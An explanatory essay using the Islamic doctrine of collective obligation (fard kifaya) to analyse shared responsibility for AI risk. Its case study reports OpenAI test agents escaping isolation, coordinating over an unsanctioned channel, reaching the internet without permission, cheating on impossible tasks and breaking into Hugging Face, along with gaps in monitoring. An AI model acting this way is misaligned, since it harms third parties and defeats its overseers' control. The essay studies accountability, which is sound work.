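# Collective obligation (fard kifaya) as a model of shared responsibility for AI risk

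## What is a collective obligation in Islamic law?

A *fard kifaya* is a duty that Islamic law places on a whole group without specifying who must perform it. If someone is drowning in front of a crowd, for example, the whole crowd has a duty to rescue them. Once one swimmer has brought the person ashore, nobody else has to enter the water. If nobody goes in, everyone who could have acted is at fault. English authors usually translate the term as "collective obligation" or "communal obligation", but it literally means "sufficiency obligation", since the duty is met once enough has been done.

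The rule has two clauses. If some people perform the duty, it lapses for the rest; if nobody performs it, all of them have sinned. The legal scholar Adnan Zulfiqar, in *Collective Duties (farḍ kifāya) in Islamic Law*, notes that premodern jurists repeated the first clause almost as a fixed formula but worded the second more freely. The first clause would do little good alone, because each person could leave the duty to the others and lose nothing by it.

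AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The developers who build a model, the companies that put it into products, regulators and users all have some power to reduce it. Often no particular party has to run a given test or report a given fault, so each can leave it to another. A duty that begins with everybody and ends when somebody has done enough looks like a plausible fit for that situation, especially as its neglect counts against everybody. But the jurists who developed this legal category were thinking about battles, burials and abandoned children, and nobody seems to have examined at length whether it fits AI risk. Western academics have written surprisingly little about the category, as Zulfiqar points out, and Muslim authors who write about AI have hardly drawn on it.

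### Obligation, sin and the accountable person

Islamic law, as Zulfiqar describes it, starts from a person's obligations, whereas modern legal argument tends to start from rights. Jurists sort human acts into five categories: obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked and forbidden. The mufti Abdullah Miqdadi (2026) quotes a standard definition of the obligatory in *The Communal Obligation (Al-Wajib 'ala al-Kifayah)*, an article for Jordan's official fatwa office, which issues opinions on religious law. By this definition, an act is obligatory if a person is rewarded for doing it and penalized for omitting it.

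The penalty is primarily sin (*ithm*), or fault before God, which is distinct from anything a court may impose. A bystander who lets a stranger drown may owe the family no compensation and still have sinned. Only an accountable person (*mukallaf*), someone with the legal capacity to bear duties, typically a sane adult, can incur this sin. A small child who saw the drowning would not share the fault.

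Jurists classify obligations in several ways. Some duties require a specific act, such as the daily prayers, while others allow a choice, such as the three ways of atoning for a broken oath. Some can be performed at any point within a set period, while others, such as a day's fast, take up the whole period. The division between individual and collective obligations concerns who must act. An individual obligation (*fard ayn*) falls on each accountable person separately, and with rare exceptions nobody can perform it for anyone else. Prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca are the usual examples.

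Individual obligations still vary with circumstances. In *The Book of Knowledge*, written around 1100, the theologian and jurist al-Ghazali explains this through the duty to learn. A person who comes of age in the morning and lives until noon must by then know how to pray. An owner of camels must learn the alms due on camels but not those due on sheep. A merchant in a town where usury is common needs to be warned about it. For collective obligations, al-Ghazali looks at the needs of a town rather than the circumstances of one person.

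Miqdadi places the collective obligation midway between an individual obligation and a recommended act. It is strictly mandatory, like an individual obligation, but a given person may leave it undone while others are doing it, as with a recommended act. Skipping a recommended act, however, is not a sin even if the whole town skips it. Jurists did recognise recommended acts that work collectively, and Miqdadi's examples include greeting another group or saying God's name before a shared meal, where one person can speak for everyone. These differ from collective obligations because if nobody speaks, the group loses a reward but commits no sin.

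Jurists discussed collective obligations both in manuals of applied law (*furu*), which set out how to wash a body for burial or who may take in a foundling, and in works of legal theory (*usul al-fiqh*), which explain what a command is, whom it binds and how to derive rules from scripture. According to Zulfiqar, though, works of legal theory mostly did not treat the topic fully until the fourteenth century. For some five hundred years before that, jurists worked it out chiefly through particular cases.

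### From the battlefield to the cupper's shop

Nearly all jurists derived the idea from verses of the Quran about war. Verse 9:122 tells the believers not to march out all together. A party from each division should instead devote itself to understanding the religion, so that it can teach the others. Verse 4:95 promises good both to those who fight and to those who stay at home, but gives the fighters the greater reward. Together, the verses establish that a community can divide its work and that those who stay behind may do so without blame. Neither verse contains the two-clause rule. The jurists themselves concluded that everyone sins if everyone stays at home, and that conclusion matters more for this report than the permission to stay behind.

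In *Fard Kifayah*, an essay for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, Yousef Wahb (2021) adds Qur'an 3:104 to the usual proofs. The verse calls for there to be, "from you", a nation that invites to good and forbids wrong. In Arabic, "from you" can refer to either part of the community or all of it. Jurists later disagreed in much the same way over whom a collective obligation addresses.

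The earliest substantial statements come from al-Shafi'i (died 820), the founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law. A passage of his *Risala*, a founding text of legal theory, circulates in English as *On Legal Knowledge*. In it, a questioner asks how much law people have to know. Al-Shafi'i replies that every sane adult must know that there are five daily prayers and a fast in Ramadan, and that usury, theft and killing are forbidden. Beyond this are detailed rules, many of them reached by analogy, which the general public cannot master and which not even every specialist can. The questioner asks whether learning these rules is a duty or voluntary. Al-Shafi'i answers that those capable of it must not all neglect it. If some acquire the knowledge, the others are free of the duty, and those who acquired it are rewarded.

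That reply already contains nearly the whole structure, including the easily missed point that the duty concerns people who are able to do the work. However, al-Shafi'i does not theorise it. Zulfiqar observes that he states the standard rule, gives its Quranic support and moves on, in a way that suggests the idea was already in circulation.

Four collective obligations appear on the jurists' lists in every period: fighting, duties to the dead, rescue and the pursuit of knowledge. The lists grew in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. In *The Book of Knowledge*, for example, al-Ghazali includes medicine because bodies need it, and arithmetic because people trade and divide inheritances. He expects readers to find this odd and answers that the basic trades have the same status, including farming, weaving, politics, tailoring and even cupping, a routine medical treatment at the time that drew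 blood with heated cups. He argues that a town without a cupper exposes its people to destruction. God sent the remedy along with the disease, he says, so neglecting it means courting death, which the law forbids.

Al-Ghazali counts a trade as a collective obligation if the community would fall into serious hardship without it. Once someone is able to practise it, the others are no longer obliged to learn it. Studying the finer points of arithmetic or medicine, which are helpful but not indispensable, is meritorious but not obligatory. The scope of the obligation therefore depends on what people need. One cupper may be enough for a small town, but this reasoning doesn't imply that one would be enough for Baghdad.

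Later compilations are longer still. Wahb's, which draws on several schools of law, includes feeding the hungry, fostering orphans, nursing the sick, freeing captives, appointing judges, giving testimony in court, organising the annual pilgrimage and working out the direction of prayer. Jurists also needed ways to rank these duties, partly because they range in importance from returning a greeting to keeping people alive. The list remains open, and in 2021 Wahb suggested that fighting the coronavirus pandemic could count as a collective obligation because the disease threatened human life, and preserving life is one of the law's basic aims. The proposal rests on the same kind of reasoning that al-Ghazali applied to cupping.

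It is less certain why the growth came when it did. Zulfiqar's explanation is partly political. When Muslim political authority was breaking up, jurists used these duties to encourage cohesion by binding neighbours together through shared tasks. They also gave the ruler a large role in administering the duties. The ruler decided how many fighters a campaign needed and when the duty to fight had ended, though a town under imminent attack could defend itself without waiting for permission. The ruler was also the guarantor for foundlings, paying for their care where necessary and punishing those who abandoned them. Duties on the whole community therefore fell on the ruler as well as on private individuals. The jurists left it implicit whether "the community" meant a town, a region or all Muslims.

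### What makes the duty collective

During the same centuries, jurists began to look for principles that covered the whole category. Al-Ghazali's definition became a common starting point. He defined a collective obligation as any important religious matter whose achievement is sought regardless of who achieves it. Taj al-Din al-Subki (died 1370) widened this to important matters "whether religious or worldly in nature", in Wahb's translation. He added that the law refers to a performer only because an act needs one. His wider definition brought the concept into line with what al-Ghazali himself had said about weavers and tailors.

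Ibn Daqiq al-Id (died 1302) also distinguished collective from individual obligations by their purpose. In his account, a collective obligation serves to gain a benefit or prevent a harm, and is neither directed at specific people nor meant to test them. For example, a drowning man is equally safe whoever pulls him out. Fasting, an individual obligation, does test the person, so it would make no sense to send a substitute.

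Sufficiency (*kifaya*), the level of performance at which the purpose of the duty is met, is a better measure of when the duty lapses than performance by a single person. Miqdadi's own summary refers to a sufficient number, but a definition Miqdadi takes from al-Amidi (died 1233) has the duty lapse as soon as one member of the group performs it. That definition suits a rescue but not the defence of a city, which one soldier cannot accomplish. Sufficiency also explains why the identity of the performer sometimes matters. Wahb reports the view of al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist, that an impious scholar's learning does not discharge the community's duty to have scholars, since people must reject his legal opinions. The community would still lack rulings it can rely on. Another jurist, al-Shirazi, asked whether angels or jinn could discharge a human community's obligation. The question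 arose from a tradition that angels washed the body of Hanzala, a companion of the Prophet who died in battle.

The jurists regarded collective obligations as religious acts as well as a practical way to provide public services, and they looked for a meaning in them beyond the useful result. Zulfiqar's best example concerns soldiers killed in battle. The community must normally wash, shroud, pray over and bury every dead Muslim, but doing this for everyone killed on a battlefield is impractical, and most jurists held that the community could omit the rites. The practical reason would have been enough to justify the exception, but it left the awkward result that martyrs and unbelievers would receive the same treatment. Al-Mawardi replied that the Quran describes martyrs as alive, and one cannot perform rites for the dead on the living. Al-Ghazali held that a martyr's blood is pure and takes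 the place of the water. Anyone who borrows the category for a secular purpose such as AI safety adopts the practical reasoning and has to decide what to do about the religious reasoning.

Scholars also disagreed about whether a duty that other people can discharge is a full duty. Some argued that it is weaker, because anyone can discharge my duty to bury a stranger but nobody else can discharge my duty to pray. Al-Amidi rejected this, reasoning that the definition of obligation covers both individual and collective duties, and that they differ only in how they end, which does not change what a duty is while it lasts. Al-Zarkashi (died 1392), who wrote one of the largest surveys of legal theory, also held that the two are equally obligatory, and Wahb gives this as the position of the Sunni schools generally. Which of the two ranks higher when they conflict is a separate dispute.

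Al-Amidi's argument seems right. In the case of the crowd, the bystanders' duty is as strict as any in the law until somebody enters the water. If it were weaker, it would be hard to explain why they are all at fault if nobody goes in and the person drowns.

### Does a second performance count?

Jurists divided collective obligations into those that bring no further benefit once someone has performed them and those that bring new benefit each time they are performed. Rescuing a drowning person is of the first kind, because a second swimmer who dives in after the rescue achieves nothing. Picking up lost property for its owner is also of this kind. Learning is of the second kind, because a town with one scholar gains from having another. So are memorising the Quran and the funeral prayer, since the prayer's purpose is to intercede for the dead and further prayers add to the intercession.

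Al-Qarafi (died 1285), a Maliki jurist in Egypt, used the same observation to explain why the law has two kinds of obligation. In his view, the law requires an act of every individual when repeating it multiplies its benefit, as with the noon prayer. When repetition adds nothing, as with rescue or clothing a naked person, the law makes the duty collective so that people do not act needlessly. This explanation is probably too simple, because the benefit of learning grows with each new learner, yet jurists classed most learning as a collective obligation. A division within the category of collective obligations, such as al-Zarkashi's, accounts for learning better.

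Some duties fit neither description. Drawing on al-Subki, Miqdadi treats defensive war as a separate case, in which one person's effort does not repeat another's because the goal has not yet been met and each defender adds something the others have not. A hundred soldiers defending a wall share a single duty, and while the wall still needs defenders, the first clause of the rule does not excuse the hundred-and-first.

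Jurists disagreed about whether performing a renewable duty again is obligatory or voluntary. Suppose one group has prayed over a dead man, so that the duty has lapsed for everyone else, and a second group arrives and prays as well. Al-Nawawi (died 1277), a leading authority of the Shafi'i school, held that the second group's prayer is as much an obligation as the first. He argued that the first group removed only the blame for not praying, and that those who pray anyway do what they would have done had they arrived in time to join the others. Al-Mutawalli, an eleventh-century Shafi'i jurist, took the opposing view. Al-Zarkashi, in a passage that Miqdadi quotes, agrees with al-Nawawi that the act remains obligatory whether or not someone has done it before.

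The answer matters because jurists attached a greater reward to obligatory acts than to voluntary ones. On al-Nawawi's view, a latecomer has the same reason to contribute as the first arrival, even though nobody could blame the latecomer for staying away. But Zulfiqar found that jurists generally preferred that people take up a collective obligation nobody had yet performed, rather than one others had already fulfilled, even where a further performance would still have brought some benefit.

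## Why is it hard to say who is responsible for harm from AI?

When AI causes harm, the bystanders are rarely as easy to identify as a crowd watching someone drown. People in several companies may have built, tested, hosted or used the software, and most of them will have known only their own part of it. Philosophers call this the many-hands problem, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

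A break-in in July 2026 illustrates the problem in unusual detail because several of the parties published accounts of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could hack software. The models were running as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found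 no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

### Three difficulties

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little control over what happened. He also rejected blaming everyone involved, because that ignores the difference between the official who pushed a policy through and the one who argued against it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, and he did not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same. His objection to blaming everyone is a problem for collective obligation, because under the second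 clause of the jurists' rule, everyone who could have acted is to blame.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in software, design and oversight. Nissenbaum saw many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

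*The Problem of Many Hands* (2012), an article about climate change by Ibo van de Poel and co-authors, defines the problem more exactly. On its definition, the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual member responsible. Blaming a person normally requires, among other things, that they contributed to the harm, knew enough and did something wrong. Each member may fail a different one of these tests, so that nobody is to blame even though the group clearly did badly. This suggests three difficulties to look for in AI, and the Hugging Face case contains some of each.

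One reason is that no single contribution is enough to cause the harm. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI supplied the models and ran the test, but other people's work also played a part. The test included tasks that the models may have had no legitimate way to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The test environment also used software from an outside company, JFrog, that had flaws nobody knew about, and some Hugging Face users had left account credentials in public view. If any one of these had been missing, the break-in might not have happened, but none of them would have caused it alone.

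The people in a position to act also lacked important information. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unsanctioned channel, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff responding to a security alert traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and also noticed the channel. But when the agents knocked out an internal service a week later, the leaders handling that incident did not realise that the channel existed or why it mattered. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

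The remaining difficulty is that nobody had the task of preventing the harm. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The staff on call on 27 June advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee on its foundation's board, but its plan after the incident included specifying which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who may stop a run. This suggests that neither the duty to respond nor the authority to stop a run had been clear enough.

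### Before the harm and after it

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about, while backward-looking responsibility is being answerable for what has happened. A lifeguard coming on shift has forward-looking responsibility for everyone in the water. If a swimmer drowns, an inquiry into backward-looking responsibility may find that the lifeguard did everything possible and is not to blame. Van de Poel and his co-authors stress that a many-hands problem may exist in one sense of responsibility and not in another.

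When no single contribution is enough to cause a harm, the problem is mainly one of backward-looking responsibility, because blame is hard to divide afterwards. This needn't stop anyone from assigning precautions in advance. OpenAI, for example, could have required monitoring of its tests without first working out how much of a future accident would be its fault. When a necessary task is assigned to no one, the problem is mainly one of forward-looking responsibility, but it also makes it hard to blame anyone afterwards for failing to act, since nobody had a duty to do the task.

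Ignorance can excuse a person after harm has occurred, unless their duties beforehand included finding out. The leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July may not have known about the agents' channel. Whether that excuses them depends on whether it was their job to ask or somebody else's job to tell them.

People can also have forward-looking responsibility without being to blame. Hugging Face was the victim, but it still had to fix the weaknesses in its systems, replace its credentials and advise its users to do the same.

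### Do autonomous agents leave a gap?

Blame is hard to assign when many people contributed to a harm. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame at all. People hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that party can predict and control what it does. But a learning machine acts on rules it acquired from experience, which no programmer wrote. In Matthias's view, its makers and operators may then lack the control that would make blame fair, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

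Parts of the Hugging Face case fit this argument well. OpenAI did not program its agents to cooperate across separate tests. It believes they did so because it had trained models to work together on other tasks and that behavior carried over. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) presented the computer as the culprit, much as Nissenbaum might have predicted.

The main reply is that people can still trace the harm to human choices. A driver too drunk to control a car is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink and then drive. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to arrange responsibility, and that the complexity of the technology does not decide this.

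California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on similar reasoning. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI describes the attack as the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events, and no court has decided which account is correct.

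But even on OpenAI's own account, the reply to Matthias looks stronger in this case. Agents had reached the internet without permission weeks earlier, and people at the company had seen it. OpenAI also later found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It ran the tests with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do at full strength. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because software that only reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm need not weaken the model. Matthias's argument would have more force if there had been no warning before the attack.

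However, the harm traces back to choices by many people: the team that saw something in May, the staff on call in June, the leaders who restarted the tests in July and whoever decided which work to monitor. Identifying them closes the responsibility gap, but the many-hands problem remains.

### Along the supply chain

Thompson was thinking of people within one government. AI also spreads the work across companies, and each company can see only part of what the others do. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit of that view an "accountability horizon". In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Aspen Hopkins, Sarah Cen and colleagues modelled the industry as a network and found that explanations of a model's behaviour can mislead after passing from one company to another. They also showed that the choices a developer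 makes about an underlying model affect the products others build on it.

The chain starts with chips and data. Nobody can train a large model without chips, but a chip maker is unlikely to know about one particular test. People who prepare data are closer to the harm. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the hacking test were impossible to break into in the required way, and they found that impossible tasks made agents more likely to cheat. Software suppliers like JFrog are somewhere in between. OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's product, so JFrog presumably could not see how the agents were using it. JFrog could fix a flaw only after OpenAI reported it, as OpenAI did on 6 July.

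OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and hosted the environment. This is an easier case than most, because several companies often divide those roles between them. There was no deployer in the usual sense. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale to the public, but the copies involved were running inside the test. Legal duties that begin when a company releases a product would have come too late.

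Other developers' safety filters made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack. The filters were a reasonable precaution against misuse, but they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked Hugging Face when it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

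Three outside evaluators arrived after the harm, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read about 1,300 records of what agents had done. But OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope also left out the topics most needed to assign blame, namely whether the company's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the planned repairs were adequate. Because there was so much material, the evaluators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, and they admit they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

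A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested legally requiring companies to accept investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers.

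Public authorities also became involved late. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI only after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state's suit accuses the company of misleading the public and of being a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices in future and give up any profits it has already made from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, but that is a better reason to hold the others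 to account too than to excuse OpenAI.

The California Attorney General and OpenAI differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that its own security alert on 19 July started the inquiry, and that contact with Hugging Face the next day confirmed the link. The defendants are OpenAI's foundation, its operating company and up to a hundred unnamed parties. Plaintiffs in California commonly include unnamed parties so that they can add people later.

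Users are at the end of the chain. ChatGPT users had no part in the break-in, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The Hugging Face users who had exposed their credentials did contribute slightly, and they could easily have avoided it. Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That is fair, but users still have to protect their accounts in the meantime.

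A model of shared duty therefore has to specify who must act before harm occurs, when several people have each seen part of the danger and any of them could raise the alarm. It also has to specify who is responsible afterwards if none of them does.

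## Who owes a collective obligation, and when does it become one person's duty?

Jurists agreed that a collective obligation lapses once enough people perform it, and that if nobody does, everyone who could have acted has sinned. They disagreed about who owes the duty before anyone has acted. Most held that God's command addresses every accountable person. Others held that it addresses the community as a single body, or only some unspecified members.

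The duty can also fall to one person, who may no longer leave it to others. Jurists called this change assignment (*taayyun*). When several people can see a danger and any of them could deal with it, the rules of assignment matter at least as much as the dispute over the command.

### Everyone, the community or somebody

The majority argued from the second clause of the rule. Nobody can sin by omitting a duty they never had. If a whole town sins by leaving a dead man unburied, the whole town must have had a duty to bury him.

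They also argued that nobody can obey a command addressed to nobody in particular. Miqdadi gives al-Ghazali's version, in which people have to know that a command addresses them before they can comply, and an unidentified "someone" cannot know this. Al-Qarafi argued more practically that if the law binds everyone from the start, each person has a reason to act, because each will otherwise face punishment. Taqi al-Din al-Subki (died 1355), the father of Taj al-Din, contrasted leaving the person unspecified with leaving the act unspecified. The law can let someone who broke an oath choose how to atone for it, but if the law doesn't specify who must act, there is nobody to make the choice.

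The other side argued from the first clause. A person's duty to pray does not lapse because a neighbour has prayed. If a thousand people owe a burial, it is hard to see how four of them can release the rest by digging a grave, so it seems simpler to say that most of the thousand never owed it. Defenders of this view also cited Quran 9:122, which calls for only a party from each division to study.

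The majority answered with the example of a debt. If Zayd owes money and Amr pays it for him, Zayd owes nothing more, but the debt was still his. Another person's act can end a duty whose purpose is a result, such as a burial or a repaid loan, but not one meant to test the individual, such as prayer. They took the verse to mean that a party can do enough to release everyone else. That reading fits other verses, such as 9:41, which order believers in general to go out and fight.

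The example of the debt seems to answer the logical objection, but it shows only that everyone could owe the duty. The argument from sin shows that everyone does owe it.

Accounts differ over who held that only some members owe it. Miqdadi names the Mu'tazila, a school of theology known for its confidence in reason as a guide to right and wrong. This attribution comes from a manual by Ibn Qudama (died 1223), a jurist of the rival Hanbali school, so it is an outsider's report. In another classical report, the Mu'tazili position is conditional, and a particular person has the duty only if nobody else performs it. But the view that only some people owe the duty also had prominent Sunni defenders. Taj al-Din al-Subki adopted it, agreeing with the theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (died 1210) and disagreeing with his own father. Al-Baydawi, who wrote a well-known handbook of legal theory, held it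 too. These attributions are compatible, and they show that the view was not peculiar to one theological school.

Its defenders disagreed about who the "some" were. In one version, they were any members at all. In another, they were the people who witness the need, such as those who attend a funeral. In a third, they were particular people known only to God. Miqdadi's description of "an unnamed, specific group" sounds most like the third version, which is also the most exposed to al-Ghazali's objection. The version about witnesses largely avoids that objection, since people at a graveside know that they are there.

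The three main readings are easier to compare in symbols. Let *G* be all the accountable people who could help with a task, let *x* be any one of them, and let *D* mean "has a duty to see that enough is done".

| Who owes the duty | In symbols | If enough people act | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every accountable person | *D(x)* for every *x* in *G* | Each person's duty ends, even for those who did nothing | Each person has broken a duty of their own |
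| The community as a body | *D(G)* | The community has done its duty | The community has failed, and a further rule must pass the fault on to its members |
| Some members | *D(x)* for at least one *x* in *G* | The duty ends for whoever had it | At least one person has broken a duty, but nothing shows who |

Jurists agreed that everyone sins when nobody acts, and only the majority's reading gives that result without further explanation. The reading that places the duty on the community easily explains why the duty lapses once some people act, because when four people bury the man, the town has buried him. But only an accountable person can sin, and a town is not one, so this reading still needs an explanation of how the town's failure becomes each resident's fault.

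Those who held that only some members owe the duty find it harder to explain why everyone is to blame when nobody fulfills it. They could say that the law expected the result from the members jointly, so all are to blame for its failure even though no individual owed it. But people are normally to blame for a failure only if they had some duty to prevent it, so this answer implies that everyone had a duty after all.

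Al-Juwayni (died 1085), al-Ghazali's teacher, explained why the fault should spread so widely. He imagined the wealthy people of a town each leaving a starving man for the others to feed, until he died. They all knew about him and could have fed him, so there is no reason to blame one of them in particular.

### Those who can, and those who can put them forward

Al-Juwayni's example works because any wealthy person can buy a meal, but many collective obligations require a skill that most people lack. Abu Ishaq al-Shatibi (died 1388), a jurist in Granada, centred his answer on this point in *al-Muwafaqat*, a work on the principles and aims of Islamic law. The passage appears in Numan Jughaym's abridged edition, *Taysir al-Muwafaqat*.

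Al-Shatibi accepts that collective obligations, considered in general, fall on everyone, but he says that each particular obligation falls only on the people fit to perform it. He cites Quran 9:122 and 3:104, both of which call for a group. He also appeals to the settled rules on public office, under which only competent people have a duty to govern. Requiring this of someone who would not know where to begin would be demanding the impossible, and the public would gain nothing from it.

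Al-Shatibi then explains how people become fit to perform collective obligations. Human beings are born knowing nothing of what is good for them, and they learn by degrees. As they learn, their natural aptitudes begin to show, and different children lean towards scholarship, leadership, a craft or fighting. Their elders should notice this, direct each child towards the work that suits them and help them with it. In time, every collective obligation will have a group of people able to perform it. For al-Shatibi, then, a community has to bring about the division of labour through education.

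This seems to support the view that only some members owe the duty, though al-Shatibi allows that everyone owes it in a looser sense. A collective obligation serves a public interest, and the whole public must make sure that someone fulfills it. Those who are capable must do the work. The others cannot do it, but they can put forward those who can, and even compel them. He relies on a maxim of legal theory that whatever is indispensable to an obligation is itself obligatory.

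Suppose a town of a thousand adults has no judge, and only two of them know enough law to serve. One of the two has to take the post. The other 998 would do harm by taking it, but they must put forward someone qualified and insist if both refuse. If the post stays empty, all thousand are at fault, the two for not serving and the rest for not getting a judge appointed. This distinction partly answers Dennis Thompson's complaint, from the previous section, that blaming everyone ignores the differences between what people did.

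Al-Shatibi thought his division removed the dispute, and in practice it nearly does. In Miqdadi's account, the majority view also holds that those who are able must perform the duty and those who are not must urge others to perform it. It is still difficult to know who is fit. Qualified people may be too modest or too idle to come forward, and townspeople who know no law may struggle to recognise someone who does.

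In *Collective Obligations from the Perspective of Imam al-Shatibi*, al-Zanki and al-Mutawwa (2022) conclude that the supporters must enable qualified people and cooperate with them, and that this concern should continue until everyone can see that the work has been done with due attention. On that reading, the 998 would still have to check that the court was sitting after a judge had taken office.

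Other jurists divided duties by ability more concretely. Al-Jassas (died 981), a jurist of the Hanafi school, did so for war. A rich person too ill to fight had to pay for someone else to go, a healthy poor person had to go if they could obtain the means to get there, and a healthy rich person owed both money and service. Someone with neither health nor money still owed sincere counsel.

In *al-Hisba*, a treatise on public offices, Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328) explained ability as power when discussing the duty to command right and forbid wrong. He argued that people owe this duty in proportion to their ability, so those who hold authority owe more of it than others. Someone can have power without competence, as when a governor who knows no medicine opens a hospital that a doctor lacks the money to open. Under al-Shatibi's division, both have a part in the duty, and the governor's part is to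 enable the doctor.

### How the duty settles on one person

Scarcity is the clearest way for a collective obligation to become one person's duty. If only one person or group can perform a task, nobody else can relieve them of it. Miqdadi's example is a doctor in a remote village with no other medical professional. The only person qualified to be a judge is in the same position. *G* then has only one member, so the three readings of the command agree. The duty falls on the doctor whether it belongs to everyone who can do the work, to some of them, or to the group as a whole.

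A shortage of suitable people can even oblige someone to acquire a skill. IslamOnline's *Who Is Bound by a Collective Obligation?*, an Arabic article on al-Shatibi, quotes the jurist al-Sam'ani as saying that a person with sound senses and a good mind must take up religious study, and may not abandon it, if nobody else in the district is suited to it.

Like the doctor, each member of a group can have an individual duty if all of them are needed. Miqdadi quotes al-Tufi (died 1316), who held that fighting becomes an individual duty for every capable person if the defence would not have enough people without them. So if a wall needs ten defenders and only ten people can fight, each of the ten has an individual obligation to do so.

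Miqdadi also writes that an individual obligation never becomes a collective one. This claim must refer to duties that are individual by nature, such as prayer. Otherwise the village doctor could never retire, even after three more doctors had settled there.

Jurists disagree about whether one of several capable people who begins a collective obligation must finish it. Hasan al-Attar, a nineteenth-century Egyptian scholar, wrote that beginning the obligation gives it the status of an individual one, so the person has to finish. IslamOnline lists this among the disputed ways a collective obligation becomes an individual one, along with asking a capable person to do a job that others could do equally well.

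Miqdadi deals with the disagreement by distinguishing three cases. A soldier who has joined the battle line has an individual obligation to stay, because one person's retreat can break the army's morale. Someone who has begun a funeral prayer, or begun to wash or shroud a body, does not acquire an individual obligation, because the law requires only that someone perform the act, but they must still complete it out of respect for the dead. A student of a trade or science has neither duty and may stop if others are carrying on the subject, because each topic learned is useful by itself, whereas half a funeral prayer is not.

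The soldier's case is hard to distinguish from that of the person washing the body, since neither may walk away. The difference may be that a second washer could take over from the first without harm, while an army cannot easily replace a soldier in the middle of a battle. A more useful test would be how much damage an interruption does. By that test, a swimmer who has taken hold of a drowning person is clearly in the soldier's position, and Miqdadi includes saving a life among the cases in which a person who begins is bound to continue. Another reason to hold the swimmer to the task, which Miqdadi does not give, is that once one person has dived in, the others on the bank stop preparing to help.

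The duty may also become one person's because others have not performed it. Ibn Taymiyya writes that forbidding wrong becomes an individual obligation for a capable person when nobody else does it. The jurists gave a good deal of attention to the separate question of what such a person must know or believe about the others' conduct. According to IslamOnline, when people have acted but have not done enough, the duty passes to those nearest, and then to the next nearest.

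### A town under attack

For example, when a town is attacked, its people are the first to acquire an individual obligation, because they are close enough to reach the walls in time. If they are too few, the obligation extends to their neighbours, and then to their neighbours' neighbours.

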